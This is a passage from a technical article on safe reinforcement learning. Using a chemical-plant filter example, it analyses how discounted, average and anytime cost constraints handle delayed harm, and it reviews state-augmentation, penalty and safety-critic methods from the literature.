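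Average cost also needs stronger assumptions about the environment than the experiments might suggest. ACPO's theory assumes that, under every policy, the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, which excludes permanent damage. Feinberg and Huang require only that the process reach one fixed state within a bounded expected time, from any starting state and under any stationary policy. Even the filter example can violate this. An agent that always changes the filter never has a leak pending, while one that always skips soon has one pending at all times, so they may have no state in common. A yearly overhaul that reset the plant would provide one. The theory of learning under average constraints is also less developed, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) calls it "poorly understood". Its method still solves a series of discounted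 problems and carries the guarantees over to the average.

The more serious problem is that a long-run average ignores harm that does not recur. A single leak with a cost of 20 contributes 20/N to an average over N steps, which is 0.02 for 1,000 steps, 0.0002 for 100,000 steps, and approaches zero as N grows. An explosion that destroyed the plant on its first day would also have a long-run average cost of zero if nothing happened afterwards, so even a constraint that required an average cost of zero would permit it. Feinberg and Shwartz observe in *Mixed Criteria* that average cost is usually insensitive to present and short-term conditions.

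If the reward is still discounted, the agent can exploit this gap by skipping every filter change for the first 10,000 steps and maintaining the plant properly from then on, which gives a long-run average cost of zero. Skipping for 20,000 steps earns slightly more reward at the same average cost. Postponing maintenance further always gives a better policy, so no optimal policy exists. *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* proposes maximising a weighted combination of a discounted and an average criterion, so that both the short term and the long term count. Feinberg and Shwartz point out that optimal policies may not exist for this kind of mixture either. They consider it more natural, and easier, to combine two discounted sums, with one discount factor close to 1.

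### A separate discount factor for cost

The designer can instead keep the discounted constraint, E[Σ γ_cᵗ cₜ] ≤ d, and set γ_c above γ_r. For example, the designer might base a γ_r of 0.99 on the owner's return on investment and a γ_c of 0.9999 on the plant's chance of closure. A one-off harm can still fit the budget if it comes late enough, but for the leak that now means a delay of about 30,000 steps.

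Feinberg and Shwartz developed the theory of such problems between 1994 and 1999. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with a single discount factor, some stationary policy is always optimal, although it may have to randomise. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that with several factors, every stationary policy can fall short of the best achievable value by a fixed amount, even with finitely many states and actions. But there is always an optimal policy that depends on the state and the time, and it can be chosen to become stationary from some step onwards. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* extends this to problems with budgets. The policy may randomise before it becomes stationary, but the number of extra actions this requires is at most the number of constraints. *Constrained dynamic programming with two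 discount factors* (1999) gives an algorithm for computing an optimal policy for one discounted cost with a limit on another.

Time matters because the balance between reward and cost keeps changing. With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the agent maximises

Σ (γ_rᵗ rₜ − λγ_cᵗ cₜ) = Σ γ_rᵗ [rₜ − λ(γ_c/γ_r)ᵗ cₜ]

At step t, a unit of cost therefore counts λ(γ_c/γ_r)ᵗ times as much as a unit of reward. If the two discount factors are equal, this weight is λ at every step. If γ_c is 0.999 and γ_r is 0.99, the weight grows by about 0.9% per step, reaching about 2.5λ by step 100 and about 92λ by step 500.

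Suppose a filter change is due every 100 steps, starting at step 0, and each skipped change causes a leak 300 steps later. The budget is now 30, enough for about two skips. The leak's cost, discounted to the time of the skip, is 20 × 0.999³⁰⁰ = 14.8, and the skip earns 1. The best plan just meets the budget when the multiplier λ is 0.011.

| Step | Growth in the weight of cost | Penalty for a skip (reward is 1) | Best plan made at step 0 | Agent that replans with the original λ |
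| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.16 | skip | skip |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.40 | skip | skip |
| 200 | 6.1 | 1.00 | skip in 15% of runs | skip |
| 300 | 15 | 2.5 | change | skip |
| 500 | 92 | 15 | change | skip |

The best plan has the structure the theory predicts. It randomises once, at step 200, because there is one constraint, and always changes the filter from step 300 onwards. Skipping a filter change is most worthwhile early on because the reward is discounted faster than the leak.

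Carmon and Shwartz (2008), in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, restate the method for finding when a policy can become stationary. For two discount factors, with cost having the larger one, the bound is approximately

N = ln(G/ε) / ln(γ_c/γ_r)

Here G is the most that the choice of policy can change the discounted reward, and ε is the smallest loss from one mistaken action, counting only the cost multiplied by λ. For the plant, G is 1.58 and ε is 0.16, which gives N = 251. The next change is due at step 300, so the formula correctly predicts when the skipping stops. The result requires finitely many states and actions. Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, notes that otherwise ε can be zero, which makes N infinite. This could easily happen with a robot that can vary its movements continuously,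 because some mistakes are arbitrarily small.

After step N, the optimal policy minimizes cost and uses reward only to break ties. This is harmless in the filter example but can be absurd elsewhere. Suppose running the plant earns a reward of 1 per step and has an unavoidable expected cost of 0.001 per step. With λ at 0.011, the optimal policy runs the plant at first but shuts it down after about 1,260 steps, even though the reward and expected cost per step haven't changed. If γ_c is smaller than γ_r, the agent eventually ignores cost instead. Combining total cost with a discounted reward means setting γ_c = 1, which makes the weight of cost grow even faster, to 152 times λ by step 500.

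### Replanning and stationary policies

The last column of the table shows the result if the agent makes a new plan at every maintenance step and restarts its clock at zero. The weight on cost returns to λ each time, so a skip always has a penalty of 0.16 and a reward of 1. Each new plan includes a few skips followed by reliable maintenance, but the agent replaces the plan before the maintenance begins. So the agent skips every change, and its discounted cost is 156 against a budget of 30. This is time inconsistency, where a plan that was best when the agent made it is no longer best, by the same criterion, when it is time to carry it out.

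The agent can avoid this by multiplying λ by γ_c/γ_r at every step instead of resetting it. Equivalently, the designer can include the time in the state, as Carmon and Shwartz do to turn the problem into an ordinary discounted one. But someone still has to decide which moment counts as time zero. If an operator restarts the software or installs a new agent in an old plant, the weight of cost falls back to λ, and the early skips become optimal again.

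In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) proves that if objectives have different discount factors, no combined reward that depends only on the current state and action can satisfy a set of plausible axioms for combining them. His alternative needs one extra parameter for each objective.

Replanning can also cause trouble with a single discount factor. The agent's plan stays optimal if it keeps the same λ, but an agent that starts each new plan with the full budget can spend that budget repeatedly. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies a stricter constraint, which requires the expected discounted cost from the present onwards to stay below a threshold after every possible history. With γ_c at 0.99, the delayed leak counts as 0.98 at the time of the skip, which fits a threshold of 1, but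 it counts as 19.8 one step before it happens. A policy that skips will reach that point, so the constraint would forbid the skip at any delay. It would also forbid a policy that skips in 5% of runs, which the ordinary budget allows. If accidents can happen under every policy, the designer has to set higher thresholds in some states, or no policy will comply.

Deep-learning methods usually train a network that chooses actions from the state alone, which limits what they can achieve with two discount factors. Suppose the network's only input at the plant is that a filter change is due. It must then skip the change with the same probability every time, and the budget of 30 allows a probability of 19%. This gives a discounted reward of 0.30, nearly four-fifths less than the best plan's 1.39. The network still meets the budget, so it loses reward but not safety. That may be acceptable, especially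 since the best plan gets its extra reward by concentrating the skips at the start.

A designer may accept this loss for good computational reasons. *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs* restricts its search to stationary policies that never randomise, because this leads to a feasible algorithm for problems with several discount factors. To recover the lost reward, a designer can give the network the time as an input. In a finite problem, the network only needs this input until step N, after which a stationary policy is enough.

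The choice between criteria depends mainly on which harms the designer expects. The table shows the cost of a leak of 20 under each criterion. For comparison, the budget in the basic filter example is 1, and the limit on the average cost is 0.01 per step.

| Criterion | One leak at step 10 | One leak at step 1,000 | A leak every 100 steps, forever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared discount factor, 0.99 | 18.1 | 0.0009 | 11.5 |
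| Total cost | 20 | 20 | infinite |
| Long-run average cost | 0 | 0 | 0.2 per step |
| Separate cost factor, 0.999 | 19.8 | 7.35 | 190 |

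## Keeping accumulated and pending harm in the state

Changing how a constraint adds up costs does not change what the agent observes when it acts. Suppose a plant is allowed at most two leaks a year. When a filter change is due, the right decision depends on how many leaks have already happened that year, but the plant may be in the same physical condition after two leaks as after none. A policy that observes only the current physical state has to treat both cases alike.

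This does not matter for a budget on average cost, but it matters for a limit on every run. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study an anytime constraint, which requires the accumulated cost to stay within a budget B at every step with probability 1. They use a problem with two steps to show how badly a policy can do if it ignores past cost:

- At the first step, a cost of B occurs with probability 1/2, whatever the agent does.
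- At the second step, the agent can take a reward x at a cost of B, or do nothing.

A policy whose state includes the first cost takes the reward only if that cost was zero, and earns x/2 on average. A policy without the first cost in its state can never take the reward, because taking it with probability p would push the total cost over the limit, to 2B, with probability p/2. It therefore earns nothing, however large x is. If B limited only the average cost, this second policy could take the reward half the time, but a quarter of its runs would then cost 2B.

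### Adding the remaining budget to the state

The usual repair is to give the policy a running record of its cost. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to the state:

1. Start with z₀ = d.
2. After each step, set zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ_c.
3. Give the policy both the physical state and z.
4. Leave the reward unchanged while z is zero or more. Once z is negative, replace the reward with a large fixed penalty n at every step.

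Dividing by γ_c expresses the remaining budget in present-step costs, so the same update works at any time. Costs are never negative, so an overspent budget stays overspent, and checking z at every step gives the same result as checking the final total. The method needs no Lagrange multiplier, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on the modified problem. In theory, if the penalty is infinite and some optimal policy has a finite expected loss, that policy stays within the budget with probability 1.

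The update also shows how discounting favours late harm. With a budget of 1 and γ_c at 0.99, z grows by about 1% for every step without a cost. By step 300 it has reached 20.4, so the agent can cause a leak of 20 without exceeding the budget. By step 600 it would be 416, enough for twenty leaks at once. With γ_c at 1, z stays at 1 until the first leak takes it to −19. Sootla and colleagues set γ_c to 1 in all their experiments with the method.

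They trained each policy five times and tested each result on 100 runs. On a pendulum swing-up task with a budget of 30, they applied the method to three common algorithms (PPO, TRPO and SAC), and every test run stayed within the budget. The Lagrangian versions of these algorithms and CPO all exceeded it in some runs. On a harder robot navigation task, a few runs with the method also exceeded the budget.

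On a double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but removed z from the policy's input. The policy then left much of its budget unused and did far worse at the task, as one would expect from McMahan and Zhu's example. Removing z made little difference on the single pendulum, where every test run starts from nearly the same position and uses up its budget at a similar rate. A designer who tests from only one starting position could therefore miss the problem.

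Because the budget is an input, an operator can also change it after training. Policies trained with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 kept to budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than policies trained only with a budget of 60.

The size of the penalty matters more when harm is late. Raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but values of 10,000 and above increased it again, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. The penalty is also part of the reward, so γ_r discounts it. With n at 200 (their usual value for the double pendulum) and γ_r at 0.99, the penalty for a leak outweighs the 1 unit saved by skipping a filter change only if the leak occurs within about 985 steps.

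### Computing a policy under an anytime constraint

McMahan and Zhu remove unaffordable actions instead of penalising them. Their method records the accumulated cost, which carries the same information as the remaining budget when there is no discounting:

1. Start with the initial state and an accumulated cost of 0.
2. For each pair of state and accumulated cost, keep only the actions that cannot take the total above B.
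3. List every new pair that these actions can lead to, and repeat until the last step.
4. Plan backwards from the last step over the listed pairs, as in an ordinary MDP.

The backward pass matters because an action can stay within the harm limit now and still leave the agent with no action that does so later. If the state includes a pending leak, this pass will detect it, however late the leak occurs.

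The planning time is proportional to H·S²·A·n·D, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of actions and n here the number of different costs an action can have. D is the largest number of different accumulated costs possible at any step. In the filter example every leak has a cost of 20, so D is at most the number of leaks plus one. But if an agent could choose whether to incur costs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on at successive steps, every combination would give a different total, and D would double with each additional step.

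McMahan and Zhu prove that the problem is NP-hard even with one state and two actions, so probably no method solves every case quickly. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, a standard NP-hard problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. At each step the agent can pack one item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost, so the best policy solves the knapsack problem. With two budgets, even finding a policy that meets both is NP-hard.

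Real cost functions are often much easier to handle. If each cost can be written in k bits, D is at most H·2^(k+1) for a single budget. A designer can also round costs down to a coarse grid, which limits D but lets the agent slightly exceed the budget. In tests on randomly generated knapsack problems, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the rounded version, which allowed an overrun of up to 10%, took about two seconds for 100 steps.

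Both methods limit a total, which suits tasks that end. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* applies the same idea to limits on the long-run average.

### Penalising only the runs that exceed the budget

Recording past cost can also help meet an ordinary budget on average cost. Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, add the accumulated cost to the state and penalise only runs that exceed the budget. The step that takes a run over the budget incurs a penalty of λ times the whole cost so far, and each later step incurs a penalty of λ times its own cost. They prove that a large enough λ always gives a policy that meets the average budget.

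The paper illustrates the difference with a choice of routes and a cost budget of 4. The risky routes have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and the safe route has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. Under the new rule, the safe route is better once 8 − 5λ is below 3, so a λ of 1.1 is enough. The ordinary Lagrangian method also penalizes the safe route's cost, so 8 − 5λ has to be below 3 − 3λ, and λ has to rise to 2.6 before the policy becomes safe.

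The rule also divides the penalty by γ_rᵗ, which exactly cancels the reward's discounting, so a violation at step 1,000 counts as much as one at step 1. But with γ_r at 0.99, the penalty at step 1,000 is about 23,000 times as large as at the start. Sootla and colleagues had numerical problems with large penalties, so a neural network might have trouble learning from penalties of this size.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues build two algorithms on this rule. Safe DQN learns the value of each action and relies on the penalty alone. Safe SAC also trains a cost critic and chooses only actions that keep the cost so far plus the predicted future cost within the budget. The results below are averages over five training runs.

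| Task | Budget | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crossing a grid with pits | 2 | Both algorithms met the budget after 1,000 episodes. One rival earned more reward but had more than twice the allowed cost. |
| Two robot navigation tasks | 15 | Safe SAC earned the most reward within the budget. CPO earned about as much but exceeded it. |
| Crossing a puddle | 8 | Safe SAC did best on both reward and cost. Safe DQN met the budget but never reached the goal. |

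The grid has 8 × 8 squares, and each run lasts at most 200 steps. Each pit has a cost between 1 and 1.5, and the agent makes a random move 5% of the time. The puddle results come from an earlier version of the paper, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023). In that version, Safe DQN also failed to complete a traffic-merging task, which the paper attributes to accumulated cost making the state space too large.

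The agent incurs the cost of a pit or puddle on the step when it enters, so the record is always up to date and these tests provide little evidence about delayed harm.

### Harm that is caused but has not yet happened

In the filter example, the record is out of date for 300 steps after every skip. Suppose a filter change is due every 100 steps, the budget is 40, which covers two leaks, and there is no discounting. The agent observes its remaining budget but not the condition of its filters, and it skips a change whenever at least 20 of the budget remains.

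| Step | Remaining budget | Leaks on the way | Remaining budget minus their cost | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | skip |
| 100 | 40 | 1 | 20 | skip |
| 200 | 40 | 2 | 0 | skip |
| 300 | 40 | 3 | −20 | skip |
| 400 | 20 | 3 | −40 | skip |
| 500 | 0 | 3 | −60 | change |

The agent causes five leaks that cost 100 in total. After the third skip, it can no longer stay within the budget, even though no leak has happened yet. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, call such states potentially unsafe, because they look safe but every available action carries some risk of reaching an unsafe state.

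Training would eventually penalise this policy, but it could not produce a good one from the same inputs. When the remaining budget is 40, the agent may have skipped three changes or none. To be sure of staying within budget, it can never skip a change, although two skips would not exceed the budget. A cost critic, such as the one in Safe SAC, is limited in the same way because its prediction depends on the same inputs.

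One fix is to add a timer to the state for each pending leak. A skip starts a timer at 300, every step reduces it by 1, and the leak occurs when it reaches zero. The state then contains everything that affects future leaks, so it has the Markov property again, and the agent can subtract the cost of pending leaks from its remaining budget. In the table, the agent would stop after two skips.

The number of possible states can grow exponentially with the delay. If the agent could skip maintenance at any step, each of the last 300 steps may have started a timer, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. If a filter change is due only every 100 steps, at most three leaks can be pending, which gives 8 combinations. A delay of k steps and an interval of m steps between decisions give about 2^(k/m) combinations. With the same 100-step interval, a delay of 3,000 steps gives about a billion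 combinations, as do ten separate filters with a delay of 300 steps each. A neural network would need only 30 inputs to represent either case, but its training data would still have to cover enough of the combinations.

A countdown also requires a known delay. If the delay varies, the state has to record the time since each skip instead, and the agent has to learn how the risk of a leak changes with that time. Timers don't undo discounting either. With γ_c at 0.99, the leak still counts as only 0.98 at the time of the skip.

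### Charging for harm when the agent causes it

The other fix is to change the cost signal so that the designer assigns the full cost of 20 when the agent skips the change and none when the leak occurs, which counts the harm only once. In the table above, the remaining budget would fall to 20 after the first skip and to 0 after the second, and the agent would then stop skipping changes. The remaining budget is the only number needed to track the harm because the timing of leaks doesn't affect the total cost when leaks are certain and costs are undiscounted.

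This removes the discount for the delay between the skip and the leak. However, a discounted budget still gives less weight to skips late in a run, so the designer also has to use total or average cost, or a γ_c close to 1.

Charging in advance requires much more knowledge than recording leaks. The designer has to know that skipping causes leaks, how much harm they do and how likely they are. If a skip leads to a leak 30% of the time, and a leak would have happened 5% of the time anyway, the skip adds 0.25 × 20 = 5 to the expected cost. This charge is right for a limit on average cost, but not for an anytime constraint. With a budget of 10, it would allow the agent two skips, although a single leak would break the constraint, so the charge has to be the full 20. If nobody knows the link between skips and leaks, an algorithm has to infer it from data, which is a credit assignment problem.

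The agent may also be able to prevent the leak after skipping the change, for example by fitting a new filter at step 100. If it has already been charged the full 20, it gains nothing by preventing the leak, so the designer has to refund the 20 when the agent prevents it. A refund is a negative cost, which Sauté RL does not allow. McMahan and Zhu allow negative costs and use them to model a car that refuels on the way.

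Potential-based shaping does not solve the problem, although it looks like a simpler way to bring a cost forward. It is a standard technique for giving an agent earlier feedback without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γ_cΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the cost of each step from s to s′. In the discounted sum, every potential except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the first and last potentials are zero, the discounted total is unchanged.

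The table shows two choices of potential for a leak that occurs 300 steps after a skip, with γ_c at 0.99. The first is the leak's discounted cost, 20 × 0.99^(steps left). The second is 20 while a leak is pending.

| Cost signal | At the skip | Each step of waiting | At the leak | Discounted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.98 |
| Shaping, discounted potential | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
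| Shaping, potential of 20 | 19.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Full charge at the skip | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The first potential moves the cost to the skip, but discounted to 0.98. The second adds almost the full cost at the skip, then subtracts 0.2 at each of the 299 steps before the leak. These subtractions have a discounted total of 18.8, which again leaves 0.98. No other potential can raise this total, because shaping always preserves the discounted sum of costs.

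Shaping is still useful when γ_c is 1. The second potential then charges 20 at the skip and refunds nothing, so the agent gets the right total 300 steps earlier and may learn faster. But the potential must depend on whether a leak is pending, so shaping requires the same information as charging directly.

### Drug doses that act over many steps

In insulin dosing, a much smaller addition to the state can be enough. Each injection lowers blood glucose for many steps, so the right dose depends on how much earlier insulin is still active. An agent that observes only the current glucose level may inject again before the last dose has finished working, and glucose can then fall dangerously low.

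Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, add one number to the state, the effective dose e. It starts at zero, and the update is

eₜ = ρeₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₁

where aₜ₋₁ is the last dose and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the drug's effect that remains after one step. If ρ is 0.8, a dose of 5 followed by a dose of 2 gives an effective dose of 0.8 × 5 + 2 = 6. A single dose of 6 at the second step gives the same number, and the remaining effect is identical from then on. The agent therefore doesn't need a timer for each dose. This restores the Markov property if effects simply add up and all fade at the same constant rate, which are common assumptions in pharmacology.

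The same method would fail for the leak, which has no effect for 300 steps and then happens all at once. Basu and colleagues distinguish a prolonged effect from a delayed one and address only the first. Insulin also takes time to reach the bloodstream, and the effective dose does not represent this delay. The method would suit a filter whose wear built up gradually, where one number for the wear could replace a list of skipped changes.

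They tested the method on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The agent chose a dose of 0 to 5 units at each step and earned a reward for keeping glucose between 100 and 150. An episode ended with a large penalty if glucose fell below 70 or rose above 200. They compared four policies:

- A fixed rule that gave more insulin at higher glucose levels had the lowest reward, and all ten of its test episodes ended with glucose too low.
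- An ordinary deep Q-network (DQN), which saw only the current glucose level, did slightly better. It gave a constant low dose.
- A recurrent network that also read the last 15 doses did much better, but often gave too much insulin after meals.
- Effective-DQN, the same algorithm as the DQN but with the effective dose added, earned about as much as the recurrent network. Glucose never fell too low in its ten test episodes.

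Effective-DQN also trained faster, taking 129 minutes per 10,000 episodes compared with 360 for the recurrent network. Reading a longer history would slow the recurrent network further, whereas the effective dose is one number however long the history is.

The two DQNs differ only in that one input, so comparing them gives good evidence that the missing information caused much of the trouble. The evidence for safety is weaker. Basu and colleagues used only one of the simulator's 30 virtual patients and removed the noise from the glucose sensor. They also point out that the method does not guarantee that glucose will stay above the danger level, because they penalised low glucose in the reward but set no constraint on it. The rate ρ differs between drugs and between patients. If the assumed rate is too low, the agent will underestimate how much insulin is still active and may give too much.

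## States from which harm can no longer be avoided

An agent that tracks its pending leaks can predict the coming harm, but it also has to determine whether it can still prevent it. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 2.5 seconds and 25 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is standing 20 metres ahead, the car will hit them at about 9 metres per second even if it brakes at once. With ten control steps per second, the impact comes about 14 steps later, and the cost signal is zero until then. The collision became unavoidable earlier, when the car kept going at full speed with the pedestrian 25 metres away.

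Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, use a car like this to introduce a distinction between two kinds of dangerous state. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, add a name for the states that are really safe:

- An unsafe state is one that the designer counts as harmful, such as a collision.
- An irrecoverable state is not yet unsafe, but every possible sequence of actions leads from it to an unsafe state.
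- A viable state is one from which some policy avoids unsafe states forever.

The designer has to specify only the unsafe states. An algorithm has to compute or learn which other states are irrecoverable, because that depends on how the environment works.

Whether a state is irrecoverable also depends on what the agent can do. In the basic filter example, the state just after a skipped change is already irrecoverable, because the leak is certain. If the agent could still fit a new filter at any time up to step 250, only the last 50 steps before the leak would be irrecoverable. Several of the methods below get harder as the time between the point of no return and the harm gets longer. That time can be much shorter than the time between the first mistake and the harm, and it gets shorter still if the agent can fix the mistake later.

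### How large a penalty has to be

The simplest way to keep an agent out of irrecoverable states is to penalise the unsafe states they lead to. Thomas and colleagues treat an unsafe state as permanent, so an agent that enters one receives a reward of −C at every step from then on. They assume that harm follows within H* steps of entering an irrecoverable state, whatever the agent does. The smallest sufficient penalty then comes from comparing two extreme cases:

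1. An action that leads to harm can at best earn the maximum reward r_max for H* steps, followed by −C forever. Its discounted total is [r_max(1 − γ^H\*) − Cγ^H\*]/(1 − γ).
2. A safe action can at worst be followed by the minimum reward r_min forever, for a total of r_min/(1 − γ).
3. The safe action is always better if the total in step 1 is below the total in step 2, which gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H\* − r_max

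With a penalty above this bound, an optimal policy never moves from a safe state to an irrecoverable one. The table gives the bound for rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99.

| Longest delay before harm, H* | Penalty per step, C | Total penalty, counted from the harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 300 | 19.4 | 1,940 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 2.3 million |

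The penalty grows exponentially with the delay because it has to cancel the discounting, but it doesn't depend on how bad the harm is. A leak with a cost of 2,000 requires the same C as a leak with a cost of 20, since the aim is to rule out leaks regardless of their severity.

If the designer underestimates the delay, the penalty fails to deter the agent. Suppose the designer of the plant assumes that harm follows within 10 steps and sets C to 0.11. The leak then carries a total penalty of 11, but it comes 300 steps after the skip, so the penalty's discounted value at the time of the skip is only 0.54. The agent skips the change because doing so saves 1, which is more than the discounted penalty.

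The bound is also higher than many problems need, because it assumes the agent might earn the maximum reward at every step before the harm and only the minimum otherwise. In the filter example, skipping gains 1 unit once, and a single penalty of 20.4 at the time of the leak would be enough to deter it, but the bound gives a total of 1,940. A late remedy would help more than a tighter bound. If the agent can replace the filter until step 250, H* falls from 300 to 50 and C from 19.4 to 0.65.

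The rule is probably unusable with neural networks for delays of 1,000 steps. The critic would have to represent a value of −2.3 million for a leak and still represent the values of ordinary operation, which lie between 0 and 100, accurately enough to choose between ordinary actions. Sootla and colleagues had numerical trouble with penalties of only 10,000.

### Looking ahead with a learned model

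Thomas and colleagues build the penalty into an algorithm called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO). It learns a model of the environment, so that most of the agent's accidents happen in simulation. After some initial data from random actions, it repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment for one episode and store the data.
2. Refit an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts the next state and reward.
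3. Find the largest and smallest rewards so far and recompute C from the bound.
4. Start from stored states and simulate H steps with the current policy, picking one of the networks at random for each step.
5. Train the critic and the policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% simulated data. Any unsafe state has the fixed value −C/(1 − γ).

H is the designer's guess at the unknown H* and should be at least as large as H*. Thomas and colleagues tried H = 5 and H = 10, found that 10 worked slightly better, and used it throughout. A longer lookahead would cover longer delays but accumulate more model error. The algorithm looks ahead only during training. An alternative is to plan a few steps ahead at every decision, but Thomas and colleagues point out that this may be too slow for a robot and leaves out rewards beyond the planning horizon.

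"Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future" tests SMBPO on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Each robot earned reward for moving forward. An accident meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head, and it ended the episode. The comparison methods included the same model-based algorithm without the penalty and four methods that learn about safety without a model of the environment. On average over five training runs, SMBPO earned at least as much reward as the model-free methods and had a fraction of their accidents. The version without the penalty learned about as fast as SMBPO but had more accidents.

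These are good results for harm that follows quickly. A robot that has lost its balance hits the ground within a few steps, so a lookahead of 10 probably covers most of the irrecoverable states. Harm that takes hundreds of steps to develop would require a far larger H, and none of the tasks includes it.

The safety guarantee also doesn't cover the algorithm that produced the results. It assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the model is calibrated, which means that for every state and action the model outputs a set of possible next states that includes the true one. It also assumes that the agent plans for the worst state in that set. In the experiments, Thomas and colleagues instead averaged over the networks in the ensemble, because planning for the worst case was too conservative and seemed to limit exploration.

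In a random environment where every state carries some small chance of harm, no state is viable in the strict sense. Even a state with a 99% chance of harm is not irrecoverable, because the agent might still avoid it. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which an action is p-irrecoverable if it leads to harm with probability at least p, even when the agent behaves as well as possible afterwards. They also assume that harm follows within H steps with probability at least q. For rewards between 0 and 1, their condition on the penalty has a solution only if qγ^H is greater than p. But q can't be greater than p, as they note, so no penalty satisfies the condition.

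The cause is discounting again. With a discount factor of 0.99, certain harm in 300 steps has the same discounted weight as a 4.9% chance of harm now. So no penalty can make the agent avoid the later harm while accepting a 10% chance of immediate harm. The extension could work if acceptable actions were much less risky than unacceptable ones, but Thomas and colleagues leave experiments with random systems to future work.

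### Estimating the probability of eventual harm

A cost critic can estimate the risk directly. If the cost is 1 in an unsafe state and the episode ends there, the expected undiscounted future cost from any state is the probability that the agent will eventually cause harm. Many methods train a critic on this signal and then block or penalise actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold.

Most of these critics discount future failures by their own factor, γ_safe, so they assign a risk of γ_safe^k to a failure that is certain to occur in k steps. With a factor of 0.99, the critic again assigns a risk of 4.9% to a leak that is certain to occur in 300 steps. In the filter example, a skip is worth refusing only if the risk is above 5%, so the critic would still allow the skip.

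In practice the factor is often much lower. When Thomas and colleagues tuned the rival methods on their four tasks, they tried γ_safe values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and settled on 0.5 or 0.6, with risk thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4. At those settings, a fall that is certain to happen crosses the threshold only one to three steps beforehand, depending on the task. Such a critic can detect an imminent fall but not a harm that develops more slowly. The low values probably suited these robots because their falls develop quickly, but a designer who used them for a chemical plant would get no warning of the leak.

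*Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) proves a bound that shows the same weakness. If harm always follows within H* steps of entering an irrecoverable state, then t steps after entry the critic's value is at least γ_safe^(H\*−t). With H* at 300 and γ_safe at 0.99, this guarantees a value of only 0.05 on entry, 0.37 when 100 steps remain and 0.90 when 10 remain. The algorithm reduces each positive reward in proportion to the critic's value, so a slow harm barely changes the reward at the moment of the mistake and reduces it substantially only later, when the harm can no longer be avoided. In tests on seven simulated robot tasks, the algorithm had considerably fewer accidents than six other methods and earned similar or higher rewards, but the harms in these tasks, such as falls, collisions and mishandled objects,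 again mostly happen soon after the mistake.

Setting γ_safe to 1 would remove the bias, but in tasks that never end, the learning rule can then have more than one solution. In a state without harm, the rule requires only that the state's risk equal the average risk of the next states. If the plant can circulate among safe states forever, the correct risk of 0 in all of them satisfies the rule, but so does a risk of 0.5. Any factor below 1 leaves 0 as the only solution. If every episode eventually ends, this problem does not arise, because the known outcomes determine the risk of all the earlier states.

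Besides discounting, another source of error is that the critic estimates risk under the agent's current policy, whereas a state is irrecoverable only if even the best possible policy would fail from there. Early in training, the agent may crash from almost every state, so the critic will assign high risk to recoverable states.

Another option is to count safe steps instead of failures. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) gives the agent a reward of 1 for every step without harm and 0 after harm occurs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a viable state has a value of 100, and a state from which the agent can delay harm for at most k steps has a value of 100 × (1 − 0.99^k). A threshold between these values separates viable states from irrecoverable ones if the critic is accurate enough.

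| Longest time before harm (steps) | Value of the irrecoverable state | Largest critic error that still allows a separation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.6 | 45 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 18 |
| 300 | 95.1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 99.996 | 0.002 |

Tan and colleagues call the permitted error very permissive, which is true for their 10-step example. But at 1,000 steps, the critic would need to be accurate to about 2 parts in 100,000. Their experiments use a threshold of 50, which detects an irrecoverable state only if harm is at most 68 steps away.

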